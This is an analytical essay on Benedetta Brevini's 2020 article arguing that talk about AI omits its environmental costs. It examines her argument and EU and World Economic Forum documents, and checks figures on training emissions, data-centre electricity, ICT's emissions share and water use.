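# Benedetta Brevini's "Black boxes, not green": the argument that talk about AI leaves out its environmental costs

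## The article, its author and the debate it joined

*Black boxes, not green*, by Benedetta Brevini (2020), is a five-page article about artificial intelligence (AI) and the environment. Brevini argues that people often hear that AI will solve the world's large problems, including climate change, but rarely hear about the energy and scarce materials it uses or the waste it creates. She concludes that anyone serious about the climate emergency has to deal with these environmental effects.

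*Big Data & Society*, an open-access academic journal, published the article in July 2020, about two years before the launch of the generative AI services that led newspapers to cover the electricity use of data centres. Its subtitle is "Mythologizing artificial intelligence and omitting the environment". In a chapter of *AI for Everyone?*, Brevini (2021) uses "myth" to mean a story that has come to be taken for common sense, so that people can hardly imagine an alternative.

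### Brevini and the political economy of communication

Before becoming an academic, Brevini worked as a journalist in Milan, New York and London for CNBC, the Italian broadcaster RAI and the Guardian, according to *Professor Benedetta Brevini*, her staff page at the London School of Economics, where she is a visiting fellow. Her main post is associate professor of political economy of communication at the University of Sydney, and by 2026 she was also a visiting professor at New York University. An older profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, also describes her as a "media activist" and lists media policy and media reform first among her research interests.

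Brevini's earlier books deal with public service broadcasting, WikiLeaks and Amazon, and two collections she co-edited, in 2017 and 2018, deal with communication and the climate. The 2020 article combined two of her existing subjects, corporate power over communication and global warming. She came to AI from this work rather than from engineering, which matters when people cite the article for facts about electricity.

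The political economy of communication is the study of who owns and controls media and communication systems, and whose power this serves. An economist might ask whether the market for cloud computing is efficient, while a political economist of communication asks who decides what gets built, who profits, and who lives next to it. The field has a Marxist strand, and its practitioners do not claim to be neutral about inequality. In *Between Power and Nature*, Brevini (2026) quotes two senior figures in the field, Peter Golding and Graham Murdock, on the aim of going beyond technical issues to moral questions of justice, equality and the public good.

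In the same 2026 article, Brevini sets out the questions about AI that the approach should address. The first is who owns and controls the infrastructure that AI runs on, and what follows when a few companies hold most of it. The second is how the AI industry and governments deal with each other, and how policy shapes what the industry builds. The third is how the industry organises its labour and how managers control that labour. The last is how those with symbolic power, roughly the power to shape how other people see the world, use it to make an unequal distribution of power look legitimate.

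Brevini wrote this list years after *Black boxes, not green*, but it helps to place the earlier article. A complaint that public talk flatters AI and hides its costs is a complaint about symbolic power. To the four questions Brevini adds a fifth, which she calls "more neglected", about what media systems physically consist of, or their materiality. For AI, this means the machines, minerals, energy and water it depends on and the waste it produces. Brevini and Murdock had already remarked in 2017 on how little attention scholars paid to the materials in media equipment, the energy it uses and the waste it becomes. Media researchers studied programmes, the companies that made them and their audiences, and mostly took the hardware for granted.

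### The return to *The Black Box Society*

The article belonged to a special theme, a collection of short pieces on Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), five years after the book's publication. Brevini edited the collection with Pasquale, a legal scholar then at Brooklyn Law School. The book starts from the double meaning of "black box", which can be a recording device, like the one in an aeroplane, or a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe while its workings stay hidden. Pasquale thinks that people now live with both, because companies record them constantly and judge them by methods that nobody outside can inspect. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never learn exactly how the lender arrived at the score.

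Pasquale distinguishes three ways of keeping a black box closed. Real secrecy blocks access with a lock or a password. Legal secrecy imposes a duty of confidentiality, such as the one a bank employee owes to customers. Obfuscation hides information in a mass of material, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. The book follows these tactics through three industries, which Pasquale calls reputation, search and finance.

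In *Revisiting the Black Box Society by Rethinking the Political Economy*, Brevini and Pasquale (2020) call transparency the "foundational normative value" of *The Black Box Society*, then ask whether it deserves that place. Transparency might be a first step towards a fairer use of algorithms, or a demand that companies easily deflect. It might also make things worse by making it seem rational to let algorithms sort people at all. Pasquale had already raised doubts in 2015, when he called transparency only "an interim step on the road to intelligibility" and warned that financiers respond to disclosure rules with more complicated deals. On this view, some transactions may be too complex to be allowed.

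Four of the eight other contributors applied the idea of the black box to a particular area of life. Ifeoma Ajunwa wrote about workplaces, where employees must hand over intimate data and then cannot see what the employer does with it. Paul Prinsloo found that universities were adopting similar tools to monitor students and personalise their teaching. Gavin Smith wrote about surveillance in cities and proposed a "right to the face". Kamel Ajji discussed finance alongside social media and described a nonprofit, inspired by the book, that rates the policies of online services.

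Two contributors looked at remedies. Margaret Hu surveyed legal proposals for protecting consumers' data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Jonathan Obar studied consent and argued in "Sunlight Alone is Not a Disinfectant" that opening the boxes is futile if ordinary users must do all the work of understanding what is inside. Mark Andrejevic and Nicole Dewandre wrote more philosophical pieces, Andrejevic on knowledge that firms can act on but cannot share, and Dewandre on Big Data as a product of Western modernity.

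In nearly all of these, the harm comes through information, when somebody collects data about a person or judges that person by a hidden rule. Brevini writes about environmental harm, which can stay hidden even when the software is public. If a bank published all its credit-scoring software, a rejected applicant might find out why the bank said no, but nobody would find out how much electricity the scoring took, where the metals in the servers came from, or what happened to the old servers. An engineer can also read a data centre's electricity meter without understanding any of the algorithms that run there. Companies could publish their total environmental impact at once, though it is harder to work out how much of it comes from AI.

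Environmental disclosure was already part of the tradition of openness that Pasquale's book defends, though Pasquale did not connect it to the environmental costs of AI. One victory the book mentions from earlier campaigns for openness is the American law that requires major federal projects to state their likely effects on air, water, plants and animals. One defeat is a court case in which the chemical company Monsanto kept the composition of pesticides from the public as a trade secret.

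Brevini's article only partly fits the editors' description of the collection's common theme. In the abstract of their editorial, Brevini and Pasquale say that every contributor critiques how states and markets build or erode common life, and the privatisation of reputation, search and finance. Mines and discarded servers have little to do with reputation or search. The article is closer to a remark in the journal's announcement of the theme, where Brevini and Pasquale complain of "narratives of tech solutionism and even salvation-ism". It attacks one case of techno-solutionism, the belief that new technology is the best answer to social and environmental problems.

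### The argument in four steps

The abstract of *Black boxes, not green* contains the whole argument in brief. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. People repeatedly hear that AI will help to solve some of the world's biggest problems, including climate change. (Empirical.)
2. Public talk about AI systematically avoids its environmental costs. (Empirical, with a judgment inside the word "avoids".)
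3. AI runs on machines, infrastructure and data centres that use up scarce resources, demand a great deal of energy, and add to waste and pollution. (Empirical.)
4. To have a chance of tackling the climate emergency, people must therefore address the environmental problems that AI creates. (A judgment, which leans on facts about scale.)

The first sentence of Brevini's abstract follows, almost word for word, a passage on the opening page of *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the AI strategy paper of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. Both list chronic diseases, deaths on the road, climate change and cybersecurity, in that order. The Commission was if anything bolder, writing that AI "is helping us" with these problems already, where Brevini has "will help". Brevini writes that "we are repeatedly told" of these benefits, and the Commission is at least one identifiable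 source of the claim.

The same paper is a small test of Brevini's claim of omission, and mostly supports it. In nineteen pages on investment, skills, ethics and law, the European Commission gives one sentence to AI's own footprint, promising to support more energy-efficient technology and so make "the AI value chain greener". It also lists "energy and data efficiency" among research topics for later funding, but a footnote explains this as training AI with less data. The issues it names for its planned ethics guidelines include work, fairness, safety and transparency, but not the environment. So the Commission knew that AI had an environmental impact but gave no idea of its size. This one paper can't show whether other governments, companies and newspapers wrote in the same way, as "systematically" implies. "Avoids" also comes close to a claim about motive, when some of the silence may have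 been ignorance.

AI undeniably uses metal and electricity, because it runs on computers. The important question is how much it uses. In her abstract, Brevini refers to "impressive amounts of energy" but gives no number. In the journal's announcement, Brevini and Pasquale make a stronger claim, writing that the article "documents" how AI's demands are "accelerating the climate emergency". In the abstract, Brevini mentions depletion, energy, pollution and waste, but brings up the climate emergency only when discussing what people should do.

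The conclusion also assumes, though the abstract does not say so, that AI's environmental harm is large enough, or growing fast enough, to matter next to that of transport, heating or steel. How large it must be depends on how one reads the conclusion. Taken literally, the words "stand a chance" imply that climate policy will fail if it ignores AI, which would require AI to be a very big emitter. A milder reading is that governments should count AI's emissions as they count those of any other industry, which would make sense even if those emissions were much smaller. AI's usefulness is no reason to leave them out, just as cement's usefulness is no reason to ignore the emissions from making it.

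Defenders of AI can reply that if AI saves more emissions than it causes, for example by running power grids better, then the net effect is what matters and silence about the costs does little damage. Brevini's argument can still hold, because she doesn't claim in any of its four steps that AI is useless against climate change, and because nobody can calculate the net effect without first knowing the costs. The reply does weaken the literal reading of her conclusion, since it would be odd to name a technology that cut emissions overall as a condition of success or failure.

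### What a five-page commentary can establish

*Big Data & Society* publishes both research articles and commentaries. A research article may run to 10,000 words and goes through double-blind review by three referees. A commentary has at most 3,000 words, including references, and takes up a question that is "timely and novel"; the journal's editors review it themselves so that it can appear quickly. The rules for special themes are a little less clear. Under the journal's *Call for Special Theme Proposals* (2020), issued for later collections, everything in a special theme goes through the "standard peer review process", which for a commentary presumably means review by the editors. Brevini was also a guest editor of the collection that includes her commentary. This is fairly common in academic publishing and no reason to think her wrong, but the article did not face the scrutiny that readers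 may assume a journal article has had.

An article this short can use a few well-chosen examples to show that influential people praise AI and leave out its environmental costs. The Commission's paper could serve as one example. To show that the omission is systematic, a researcher would have to choose a body of texts (such as every national AI strategy from 2017 to 2020 and a sample of newspapers), decide in advance what counts as mentioning an environmental cost, have at least two people read and classify the texts separately, and report the counts, including those that don't fit the argument. Describing the method alone would take up a good part of 3,000 words.

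Measuring the environmental costs takes even more space. A researcher needs meter readings or company data, and has to decide whether to count making the chips as well as running them, and how much of a data centre's costs to attribute to AI when the centre also handles email and video. Each of these choices can change the result. An author with five pages can only cite figures from other researchers who have made those choices, so the empirical part of the argument is only as strong as their studies.

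## How AI is said to become a myth that hides its environmental costs

Brevini accuses people of "mythologizing" AI, using a theory she takes mainly from Vincent Mosco, a Canadian sociologist of communication. In *The Digital Sublime* (2004), Mosco observed that with almost every new technology, people declare that some era has ended, and they rarely mention the similar declarations made about the previous technology. He called the result "widespread historical amnesia", a phrase Brevini quotes in *Creating the Technological Saviour* (2021). In the 1950s, popular accounts announced machines that would soon outsmart the human mind, and in the 1990s enthusiasts expected the internet to begin a new era of democracy. On Mosco's account, disappointment with one technology does little to weaken such beliefs, because each generation transfers them to the next technology.

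Brevini uses ideas from the French critic Roland Barthes and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci to explain how a promise turns into common sense. Barthes thought that myths favour those who already hold power. Gramsci described common sense as a changing stock of ideas that absorbs scientific and philosophical opinions once they have entered ordinary life. A minister who hears often enough that AI is the future may stop asking whether to adopt it and ask only how fast. Other options, such as leaving a service as it is or making the computers publicly owned, no longer come up, and governments adopt the technology "without the benefit of an informed debate".

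People can overlook environmental costs in the same way. Someone who thinks buying a machine is inevitable has less reason to ask what it costs to run than someone still deciding whether to buy it. This can happen even when the promise is true, so proof that AI helps the climate would not refute the theory, which also makes the theory hard to test.

### Three myths in European policy

In the 2021 chapter, Brevini applies the theory to the European Union's plans for AI. She reads the declaration on AI that the member states and Norway signed, two communications that the European Commission published in 2018, two reports by its High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2019, and its White Paper of February 2020. The expert group had 23 members from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Brevini finds three myths in these documents:

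1. AI will solve the biggest problems of humanity and of capitalism. The expert group, for example, expected AI to help with gender balance, climate change and the use of natural resources.
2. AI is inevitable, and Europe must hurry. The Commission warned that European industry "cannot miss the train", and in the White Paper it called on hospitals, transport services and other public bodies to start using AI rapidly.
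3. AI will surpass human intelligence.

The evidence for the second myth is good, because the documents are full of such language, but the evidence for the third is weak. Brevini's main quotation is a remark by the Commission that trained algorithms can classify objects more accurately than people in a growing number of cases, which was a narrow and correct claim.

None of the three myths is about AI's environmental costs. Brevini turns to these only in her conclusion, where she writes that the environmental question has been "so consistently and artfully ignored". But the official texts she draws on had already raised it before her 2020 article appeared. In its first communication, which she quotes repeatedly, the Commission promises a greener "AI value chain", but she doesn't mention this. In its ethics guidelines, the expert group asks developers to examine the energy and other resources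 that training a system consumes. In the White Paper, the Commission calls for attention to AI's environmental impact over its whole life cycle and supply chain. These passages are short and contain no figures, so Brevini could fairly have called them inadequate.

"Artfully" also implies that somebody meant to hide the costs. Brevini blames lobbying by technology companies, and mentions Google's funding of British universities, Facebook's $7.5 million gift to the Technical University of Munich, and an American research programme on fairness in AI that Amazon helped fund. These examples show that companies pay for research on AI ethics, but not that any company kept the environment out of a government's plans.

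In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) asked a similar question with a more explicit method. They coded three European texts from 2019 to 2025 along eight dimensions, such as the future each text presents as desirable and whether AI appears in it as a problem or a solution. Like Brevini, they conclude that European policy treats technology as the answer to social problems. One of their examples is the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which credits AI with "economic, environmental and societal benefits". The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' energy consumption, so European law now covers at least one of AI's environmental costs.

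### Techno-solutionism and ecomodernism

The writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the term "solutionism" in 2013. He meant the habit of treating complicated social situations as neat problems that the right algorithm can solve, and he warned that the solutions might do more damage than the problems. A solutionist might try to cut emissions from city traffic by finding better routes, without asking whether the city needs so many cars.

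Brevini (2024), in *Inteligência Artificial, Soluções Artificiais*, traces ecomodernism to *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), written by a group associated with the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank. The group regards climate change as fundamentally a technological challenge and, as Brevini reads them, encourages unlimited economic growth. She finds a similar view on the left in Aaron Bastani, who expects wind and solar power to supply more energy than people will know how to use.

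Brevini presents ecomodernism and solutionism as closely related, and people who hold one view often hold the other. But people can hold either view and still acknowledge AI's environmental costs. An ecomodernist can admit that data centres use a great deal of electricity and argue that the world should build more clean power stations. A solutionist can treat that electricity use as another thing for AI to optimise. Brevini's main disagreement with the ecomodernists is over whether capitalism causes the ecological crisis, and measuring AI's environmental costs would not settle that.

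### A worked example: the World Economic Forum's report

In the 2024 article, Brevini illustrates the promise with *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for the Earth* (2018), a report by the consulting firm PwC and the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings. The report lists more than 80 existing uses of AI for six problems (climate change, biodiversity, oceans, water, air and natural disasters), from forecasting the output of wind farms to mosquito traps that recognise which mosquitoes to catch. It then describes nine possible "game changers", including driverless electric cars and power grids that balance themselves, and five more for the 2030s. PwC and the Forum write that if people get this right, it "could create a sustainability revolution". PwC thanks employees of Microsoft, IBM and Palantir, among others, for contributing to the report.

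Brevini's quotations make the report look less cautious about AI than it is. She quotes passages about the opportunities from the preface and the conclusion. In each case, the next sentence in the report is a warning, first that new technologies could worsen existing threats to the environment, then that AI could amplify many of today's risks. PwC and the Forum also say that driverless city fleets may be decades away and that extra traffic could cancel part of the savings.

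But nearly all of their warnings concern how people use AI or what happens when it fails. They sort the risks into six groups: performance, security, control, ethical, economic and social. A flood-warning system might give false alarms, hackers might attack a power grid, or poachers might get hold of software meant to protect animals. None of the groups covers the energy, water or metals that AI itself needs.

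Four passages in the main text come close:

- PwC and the Forum warn that automation and AI-informed marketing could increase "resource use, waste and demand for energy". The increase they have in mind comes from people buying more goods, not from running the computers.
- They call the supercomputers that run climate models "energy-hungry", and suggest that AI could reduce the need for them.
- They report that Google used AI to cut power use in its data centres by 40%. The figure in fact applied to the energy for cooling, which is only part of what a data centre uses.
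- They advise technology companies to build "environmental considerations" into their designs, without mentioning the companies' own electricity use.

Computers' energy use therefore appears in the main text mostly as a problem for AI to solve. Brevini's charge of omission is fair here, and more serious than it would be against a general paper on AI, because the report is entirely about AI and the environment.

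The report also provides a small example of a promise coming to be treated as a certainty, as Mosco describes. PwC and the Forum write that the climate benefit of driverless cars depends partly on combining them with public transport and making the fleets zero-emission. In the same month, the Forum published an article by Herweijer (2018), one of the report's lead authors. The caption under its photograph of a self-driving car omits these conditions: "AI-guided autonomous vehicles will help lower greenhouse gas emissions."

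### Is the promise only a myth?

Brevini accepts that AI has real environmental uses. In the 2024 article she describes Treeswift, a company that maps forests with drones and machine learning, and researchers who used AI to project rainfall and river flow in a mountain basin in northern China. She also cites David Rolnick and colleagues, who in 2019, a year before *Black boxes, not green*, surveyed how machine learning might help with climate change. According to The Syllabus' *Benedetta Brevini on the AI sublime bubble*, she objects that such projects distract people from the economic causes of the crisis.

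At least one of the nine "game changers" of 2018, better weather forecasting, has largely arrived. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was among the best at predicting the paths of storms. Better warnings can save lives, but they don't reduce emissions, so they can't offset the emissions of a data centre.

That requires an estimate of the emissions AI has prevented, and such estimates are harder to trust. Google claimed that five of its AI products helped others cut emissions by 26 million tonnes in 2024. Even at face value, this is only about 0.05% of the world's yearly emissions, which exceed 50 billion tonnes. Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026) disputes 6 million of those tonnes, which Google attributed to a tool that maps how much sun a roof receives.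 The figure is an estimate of all the emissions that the solar panels avoid. Crediting the tool would require knowing how many owners would have installed panels without it, and that may be most of them.

In February 2026 the energy analyst Ketan Joshi published an audit of 154 claims, made by companies and institutions, that AI will be a net benefit to the climate. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), a press release from one of the environmental groups that commissioned the audit, describes 74% of the claims as "unproven". The Green Web Foundation, another sponsor, adds that 26% cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence. Since 74% and 26% add up to 100%, "unproven" seems to mean that the speaker cited no academic paper. This is a reasonable complaint about companies that want credit for helping the climate, but a claim can be true without a cited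 source, so "hoax" is too strong a word for what Joshi measured.

More usefully, Joshi looked for cases in which consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to substantial and verifiable cuts in emissions and, according to Friends of the Earth, found none. Forecasting models and chatbots are both called "AI", but the costs of one can't be inferred from the benefits of the other. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the word has no single, clear referent, and that claims about one system often don't apply to another. Their point applies to PwC and the Forum, who credit "AI" with work ranging from wind forecasts to whale research, and to Brevini when she writes about the environmental costs of "AI" as a whole.

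So the promise is partly true and partly unsupported. The myth is the inference that because some AI tools are useful, AI as a whole is good for the climate.

### Is the environment still left out?

Brevini claimed in 2020 that public discourse "systematically avoids" the environmental costs of AI. If "systematically" means that nearly everyone avoids them, she would be wrong if a sizeable share of ordinary news stories and policy papers discussed them. She might instead mean that the people who profit from AI avoid them, in which case newspaper coverage matters less, and a critic would have to show that companies and their partners in government bring up the costs as readily as other people do.

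A fair test also needs the right sample. The best texts to count are those that promise AI will help the environment, because they have no good reason to leave out its environmental costs, whereas a paper about AI in radiology may have good reason not to discuss water. Even among texts that make this promise, some mention the costs. Josh Cowls and colleagues, whom *The Problem of Sustainable AI* quotes, recommend AI as a tool against climate change and also call for reducing "AI's carbon footprint".

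Research on how people talk about AI offers some indirect evidence. Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) counts AI as a "sustainability game-changer" among the strong new stories about the technology, so the promise has not faded. For *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025), Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat read 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts and ten by people who feared catastrophe. The researchers argue that both camps' assumptions about the future leave less room for democratic decisions, which is close to what Mosco and Brevini say about alternatives. Environmental cost is not among the four themes they discuss, but this is only weak evidence of omission, because they chose the texts by hand and say their list of themes is incomplete.

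News coverage has changed a great deal since 2020. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy gives examples from 2023, including a BBC headline that the AI industry could use as much energy as the Netherlands. Luccioni and LaCroix write that by November 2026, opposition to large data centres had become one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections, and that polls showed most Americans opposed building more of them. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand had all temporarily halted construction. This opposition is hard to reconcile with Brevini's statement in the 2021 chapter that myths make alternatives "virtually impossible" to conceive, since many people have conceived of the simplest alternative, which is not to build the data centre.

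International bodies have also addressed the subject. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation against using AI systems that do disproportionate harm to the environment. A year later the European Commission estimated that information and communication technology as a whole uses 5–9% of the world's electricity.

Brevini acknowledges the change in her 2026 article, writing that AI's environmental impact "is coming under scrutiny for the first time" but that the reporting still gives "only a narrow view" of the costs. The headlines from 2023 show that the scrutiny began earlier than she suggests. Her complaint about narrowness is more plausible, although she has not counted the stories to support it. The protests and headlines above are all about electricity, water and data centres, and none is about mines or discarded chips.

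This later attention to AI's environmental costs can't show that Brevini was wrong in 2020. The European guidelines and White Paper do contradict her if she meant that everyone avoided the subject. But if she meant that people who promoted AI usually ignored its environmental costs or gave them only a sentence, the Forum's report and the Commission's first communication support her, though two documents are a small sample. By 2026 people were discussing the subject, but many of the figures were missing. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues argue in *Misinformation by Omission* that developers have become less open about the resources their models use even as the models have grown.

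## The energy and resource figures, and how they stand now

The abstract of *Black boxes, not green* contains no numbers, so readers have to use Brevini's later texts to check her claim about AI's environmental impact. Two of them give figures, the 2024 article, which translates a chapter she published in 2023, and the 2026 article. In both, she follows the supply chain from mining, through training and running AI systems, to disposing of old machines. Many of the figures she quotes cover far more than AI.

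### Mining

Brevini's only figure for mining is a European Commission forecast that the EU's use of lithium, mostly in batteries, will rise by 3,500% by 2050. In the 2024 article, she uses it to illustrate her claim that AI is making the demand for minerals grow exponentially. But the increase has little to do with AI, because most of those batteries will go into electric cars as part of the effort to stop burning oil. In the 2026 article, she repeats the forecast but no longer names AI as the cause of the growing demand.

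Servers contain mined metals, but neither text gives an amount. Researchers know more about the greenhouse gas emissions from mining the materials and making the equipment. Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021) estimate in *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT* that these "embodied" emissions make up roughly 23% of the total for information and communication technology (ICT), which includes data centres, networks and devices. The share is about half for phones and other user devices, and lower for data centres because their machines run day and night. Emissions figures also exclude local damage. Brevini cites a report on lithium mining that leaves Indigenous communities in Chile short of water.

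### The "five cars" figure

Both of Brevini's texts contain the best-known number about AI and the climate. She writes that a common language model can emit more than 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (all greenhouse gases, expressed as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). This is about five times what an average American car emits in its lifetime, including fuel.

The number comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), who wanted to show language-processing researchers what their experiments cost. They ran several models for up to a day each, measured the power the processors drew, and multiplied it by the full training times that the models' developers had published. They then added 58% for cooling and other overheads, the world average for data centres, and assumed average US emissions per unit of electricity.

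The 284 tonnes is their estimate for a neural architecture search, an automated search that tries many designs of a neural network. Researchers at Google had used one to improve the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had reported that the search took 979 million training steps in all. The larger of the two standard Transformers needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight graphics processors, which together with the rest of the machine drew about 1.5 kilowatts. At that rate, the whole search would take 274,120 hours:

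274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 (overheads) × 0.954 pounds per kWh ≈ 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes

Strubell and colleagues' figure for the search is in effect the emissions from training the larger Transformer 3,263 times. They estimated that training it once emitted 87 kg and that training the smaller one emitted 11.8 kg, about 1/24,000 of the search's emissions. So the workload Brevini describes should not be called "common".

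The estimate for the search was also 88 times too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated it from Google's records and got 3.2 tonnes, about a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that every candidate design was trained at full size, but Google's researchers had tested the candidates on a small substitute task and trained only the best ones at full size. For an organisation with average equipment, Strubell's estimate would have been 18.7 times too high. Google's more efficient chips and data centres account for the rest of the gap.

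Most of Patterson's co-authors worked at Google, which benefits from a low estimate. But three of them had run the original search, so they knew what it involved, and they accept that an outsider could easily have missed the substitute task. They add that others can reuse the design a search produces. When Google used the improved design to train a chatbot called Meena, it cut emissions by about 48 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

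Luccioni and colleagues, including Strubell, traced how the number spread. One author posted the 2019 paper's summary table on social media, and MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked up the story. The table was easy to misread because it lists the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)". In April 2025 Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9% still applied the five-cars figure to training a language model.

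Brevini adds a comparison from her 2021 book, that 284 tonnes equals roughly 100 return flights from London to New York. She must mean flights by 100 passengers rather than 100 aeroplanes, because a full jet emits about 180 tonnes on a return trip between San Francisco and New York, according to Patterson and colleagues.

The same table had a better-founded number for Brevini's purpose. Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of one of their own projects, a program that analyses sentences, and found that it had taken 4,789 training jobs over about six months. Training the finished program once emitted 39 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, but developing it emitted 78,468 pounds, or about 36 tonnes. That supports her general point that published models involve a lot of computing that readers don't see, without guessing what happened inside Google.

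Several developers have since reported their own emissions. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper on an open language model, tests the 284-tonne figure by tracking emissions across the whole project. It reports 31.7 tonnes, about a ninth as much. The largest models have produced far more than 284 tonnes.

| Workload | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Compared with 284 tonnes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Transformer, one training run | 0.0118 | 24,000 times less | Strubell and colleagues |
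| Google's architecture search, corrected | 3.2 | 88 times less | Patterson and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, development and training | 31.7 | 9 times less | *GPT-NeoX-20B* |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 552 | 1.9 times more | Patterson and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, 2025) | 1,354 | 4.8 times more | Luccioni and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 8,930 | 31 times more | Luccioni and colleagues |

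These figures depend heavily on where the computers are. GPT-3 took about two and a half times as much electricity to train as BLOOM, an open model from 2022, but caused 18 times the emissions, because BLOOM's developers used low-carbon French electricity. So there is no typical footprint for "an AI model", in 2019 or now. But the models that most people use today are large, and applying the five-cars figure to the largest of them would understate their emissions.

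Brevini's figure for a single model also leaves out inference, the computing a finished model uses each time it produces an answer. In 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia estimated that inference made up 80–90% of the computing work, and Amazon put it at 90% of demand in its cloud.

### Electricity in data centres

In the 2024 article, Brevini writes that data centres use an average of 200 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year, more than Iran. This was about right for the late 2010s, since a study that Freitag and colleagues cite put the total at 205 TWh in 2018. But it conflicts with her previous sentence, which puts cloud computing's energy use between the national consumption of Japan and that of India. Both countries use several times 200 TWh, and cloud computing can't use more electricity than the data centres it runs in.

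In the 2026 article, Brevini updates the figure to 240–340 TWh for 2022, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a later, higher IEA estimate of about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In the IEA's main scenario, data centres use around 1,000 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity and more than Japan uses today.

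AI accounts for only part of these totals, but their growth gives a rough upper limit on its use. If AI had used almost nothing in 2018 and caused the whole increase since then, it would have used about 210 TWh in 2024, half of what data centres used and less than 1% of the world's electricity. At the carbon intensity that Freitag and colleagues assume for the world's electricity (0.63 kg per kilowatt-hour), this would have produced about 130 million tonnes of emissions, under 0.3% of the world total. The real figure is probably well below that, because other services grew too.

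The IEA expects AI to cause most of the increase of nearly 600 TWh in data centres' annual electricity use between 2024 and 2030. If "most" means at least half, AI would add at least about 290 TWh to annual use by 2030, more than all data centres used in 2018.

### The 14% projection

Brevini's largest figure, which appears in both texts, is that ICT could produce more than 14% of the world's emissions by 2040. She leaves out two qualifications in the abstract of her source, Belkhir and Elmeligi's *Assessing ICT global emissions footprint* (2018). The growth would happen "if unchecked", and the 14% is a share of the world's emissions in 2016, not in 2040. If total emissions fell to half their 2016 level by 2040, the same ICT emissions would be 28% of the total. Belkhir had already left out the second qualification himself in an essay for general readers, McMaster University's *How smartphones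 are heating up the planet*.

In the 2024 article she next says that data centres will account for 45% of "this footprint", up from 33% in 2010, and networks for 24%. The 45% and the 24% are Belkhir and Elmeligi's figures for 2020, as *Energy Efficient Deployment and Orchestration of Computing Resources at the Network Edge* (Shalavi, Perin and colleagues, 2022) makes clear. Brevini gives no year for them, so a reader will assume 2040 and may conclude that data centres alone are heading for about 6% of the world's emissions.

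The figure for 2020 was itself too high. Belkhir and Elmeligi used data from 2008 to project that data centres would emit 495 million tonnes in 2020. Belkhir later told Freitag and colleagues that this was an overestimate. Two other estimates in their comparison, one of them for 2018, are between 127 and 129 million tonnes, about a quarter as much.

The 14% can't be AI's footprint, because most of what Belkhir and Elmeligi counted has nothing to do with AI. Their total includes phones, tablets, laptops, monitors and communication networks as well as data centres. Belkhir's essay is mainly about smartphones, whose emissions come mostly from manufacturing, and he advises readers to keep their phones longer. He and Elmeligi also published in 2018, before generative AI was widely available to the public, so their projection doesn't include it.

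Later estimates put ICT as a whole well below the path to 14%. Freitag and colleagues reviewed the main studies and estimated its share of world emissions in 2020 at 1.8–2.8%, or 2.1–3.9% after adding parts of the supply chain that the studies had missed. Ericsson's *ICT sector carbon footprint 2020* gives 1.4%, more than half of it from user devices. Ericsson makes network equipment and has an interest in a low number, and some of the industry data behind such estimates are confidential. Ericsson also forecasts that the sector's emissions will fall by 2030 as it uses more renewable power, but this forecast is higher than the one it made in 2024, partly because of AI.

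### Water, and what companies disclose

In the 2026 article, Brevini cites company reports that Google's data centres used 20% more water in 2022 than in 2021, and that Microsoft's water use rose by 34% to nearly 1.7 billion gallons (about 6.4 billion litres). She links both increases to the launch of generative AI services in 2022. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, so people using it can hardly have caused them. Training new models may have contributed, but Google's figure covers everything its data centres do, and Microsoft's covers the whole company.

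Some companies have since published figures for single requests. The most detailed are in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that in May 2025 the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, caused 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. That much electricity would run a television for less than nine seconds. The electricity figure covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors beside them, machines on standby and the cooling. Counting only the AI chips, in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

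The measurement leaves out a good deal:

- It excludes the training of the models, the networks outside Google and the user's own device.
- It covers text prompts only, so it gives no figure for making images or video.
- A median hides the expensive requests. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Multiplying it by the number of prompts would therefore give too low a total, and they don't publish the number of prompts anyway.
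- The water is what Google uses to cool its data centres. Power stations that supply the electricity may use more.
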